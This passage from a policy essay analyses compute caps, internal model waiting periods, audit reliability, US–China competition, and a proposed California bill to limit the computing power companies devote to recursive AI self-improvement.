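Larsen and Dean think a determined company could defeat the basic procedure, but that additional measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. By Greenblatt's formula, its algorithmic research would go about 16% faster than the regulator intended. That error is tolerable for a rule meant to halve the speed.

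Waiting periods raise the same question. Under Anthropic's rule, staff may use a new model in its first 14 days for anything except research "aimed at" better capabilities, so an auditor has to judge what the research was for. annawang's version allows only safety testing, which an auditor can check much more easily. But it also prevents safety researchers from using the best model for their other work, and they need that model most if safeguards are to catch up.

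Neither a cap nor a waiting period works if a company does the restricted research on chips that the auditors don't know about. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore considers audited disclosures equally necessary for both.

### Whether rivals would gain

A company that waits while its competitors do not will fall behind. Häggström criticises Amodei for being unwilling to adopt the longer wait unless OpenAI and others do the same. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever the competition does. Amodei answers that Anthropic has more influence as a leading company. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then become interested in adopting it. A 14-day wait will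 be a fair test of this, since competitors can easily copy it. A law that applied to all the leading companies would remove the problem within the United States.

A US limit on how much AI speeds up research would not apply to China. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and any measure strong enough to slow research substantially raises the same worry. Forethought's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) responds that the real US advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a research lead of a few months. As AI improves, computing power increasingly provides research labor and speed, because more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments. The limit might therefore slow the US little overall, if at all.

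The AI Futures Project adds that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, because weaker American models would give Chinese companies less to copy. These companies learn from American models by distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' answers, and they could also steal American algorithms and weights.

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail: China might pool its computing power when the US can't, export controls on chips might break down, or the US might lose its lead by accident. The first is a real problem for a compute cap. If China had 1 unit of computing power and the US had 9, American companies under a 15% cap would use 1.35 units for capabilities research. If China used two-thirds of its unit for the same purpose, the US as a whole would still have twice as much. But if five American companies divided the 1.35 units equally, each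 would have 0.27, and a pooled Chinese project would have about two and a half times as much as any of them.

The American advantage in chips lets the US accept a moderate cap without falling behind China, but a strict enough cap would still put it behind. A regulator could allow for this by setting the cap in line with Chinese research compute, as far as anyone can estimate it. Lifland, who wants many years of slowdown, accepts that the US lead is far too short for that and concludes that it will probably take an agreement with China.

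### California's bill

On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's legislative session, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a sponsor. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that a company may devote to recursive self-improvement, and would make companies wait before using new models internally to train others. Companies would report every month how much computing power goes to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. The California Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter and adjust them.

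Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them. Sparing smaller companies is sensible, but somebody will have to measure the laboratories' speed just to decide which ones are covered. The cost of the independent evaluation is also undecided.

The bill has some political support. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that included a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that his successor, Xavier Becerra, had promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a legislative package, introduced on the same day as Becker's bill, that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

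How much the cap restricts will depend on the definition of recursive self-improvement. Newsom's recommendations define it as a model designing its own successor without human input. Amodei says AI can't yet do this, so a cap on this alone would restrict nothing today. Later, a company could avoid the cap by keeping one person in the process. Larsen and Dean's broader category of capabilities research avoids this weakness, and a similar category is already separated out in the bill's monthly reports.

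Quarterly adjustment is the bill's best feature. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues for brakes that a government can tighten or release, because nobody can predict when the critical period will come and a pause at the wrong time may be wasted. The regulator can keep the ceiling fixed at 2 and still change the cap and the wait as often as necessary to keep companies under it.

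Suppose the cap is 15%, the ceiling on algorithmic progress is 2, and a quarterly review finds a company at 2.4. Its research has to slow by a sixth. By Greenblatt's formula, the regulator would have to lower the cap to about 10%, and further to allow for chips the company buys during the next quarter. If better models are raising the company's speed by 10% a month, the regulator could instead lengthen the wait by about two months.

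The cap would work within days, because the company only has to reassign its chips. A longer wait would lower the speed at once only if the company also had to stop using models its researchers already use. If it could keep those, the extra two months would apply to its next model, and the company would stay above the ceiling in the meantime. A law that uses waiting periods to enforce a ceiling should specify whether a longer wait applies to models already in use.
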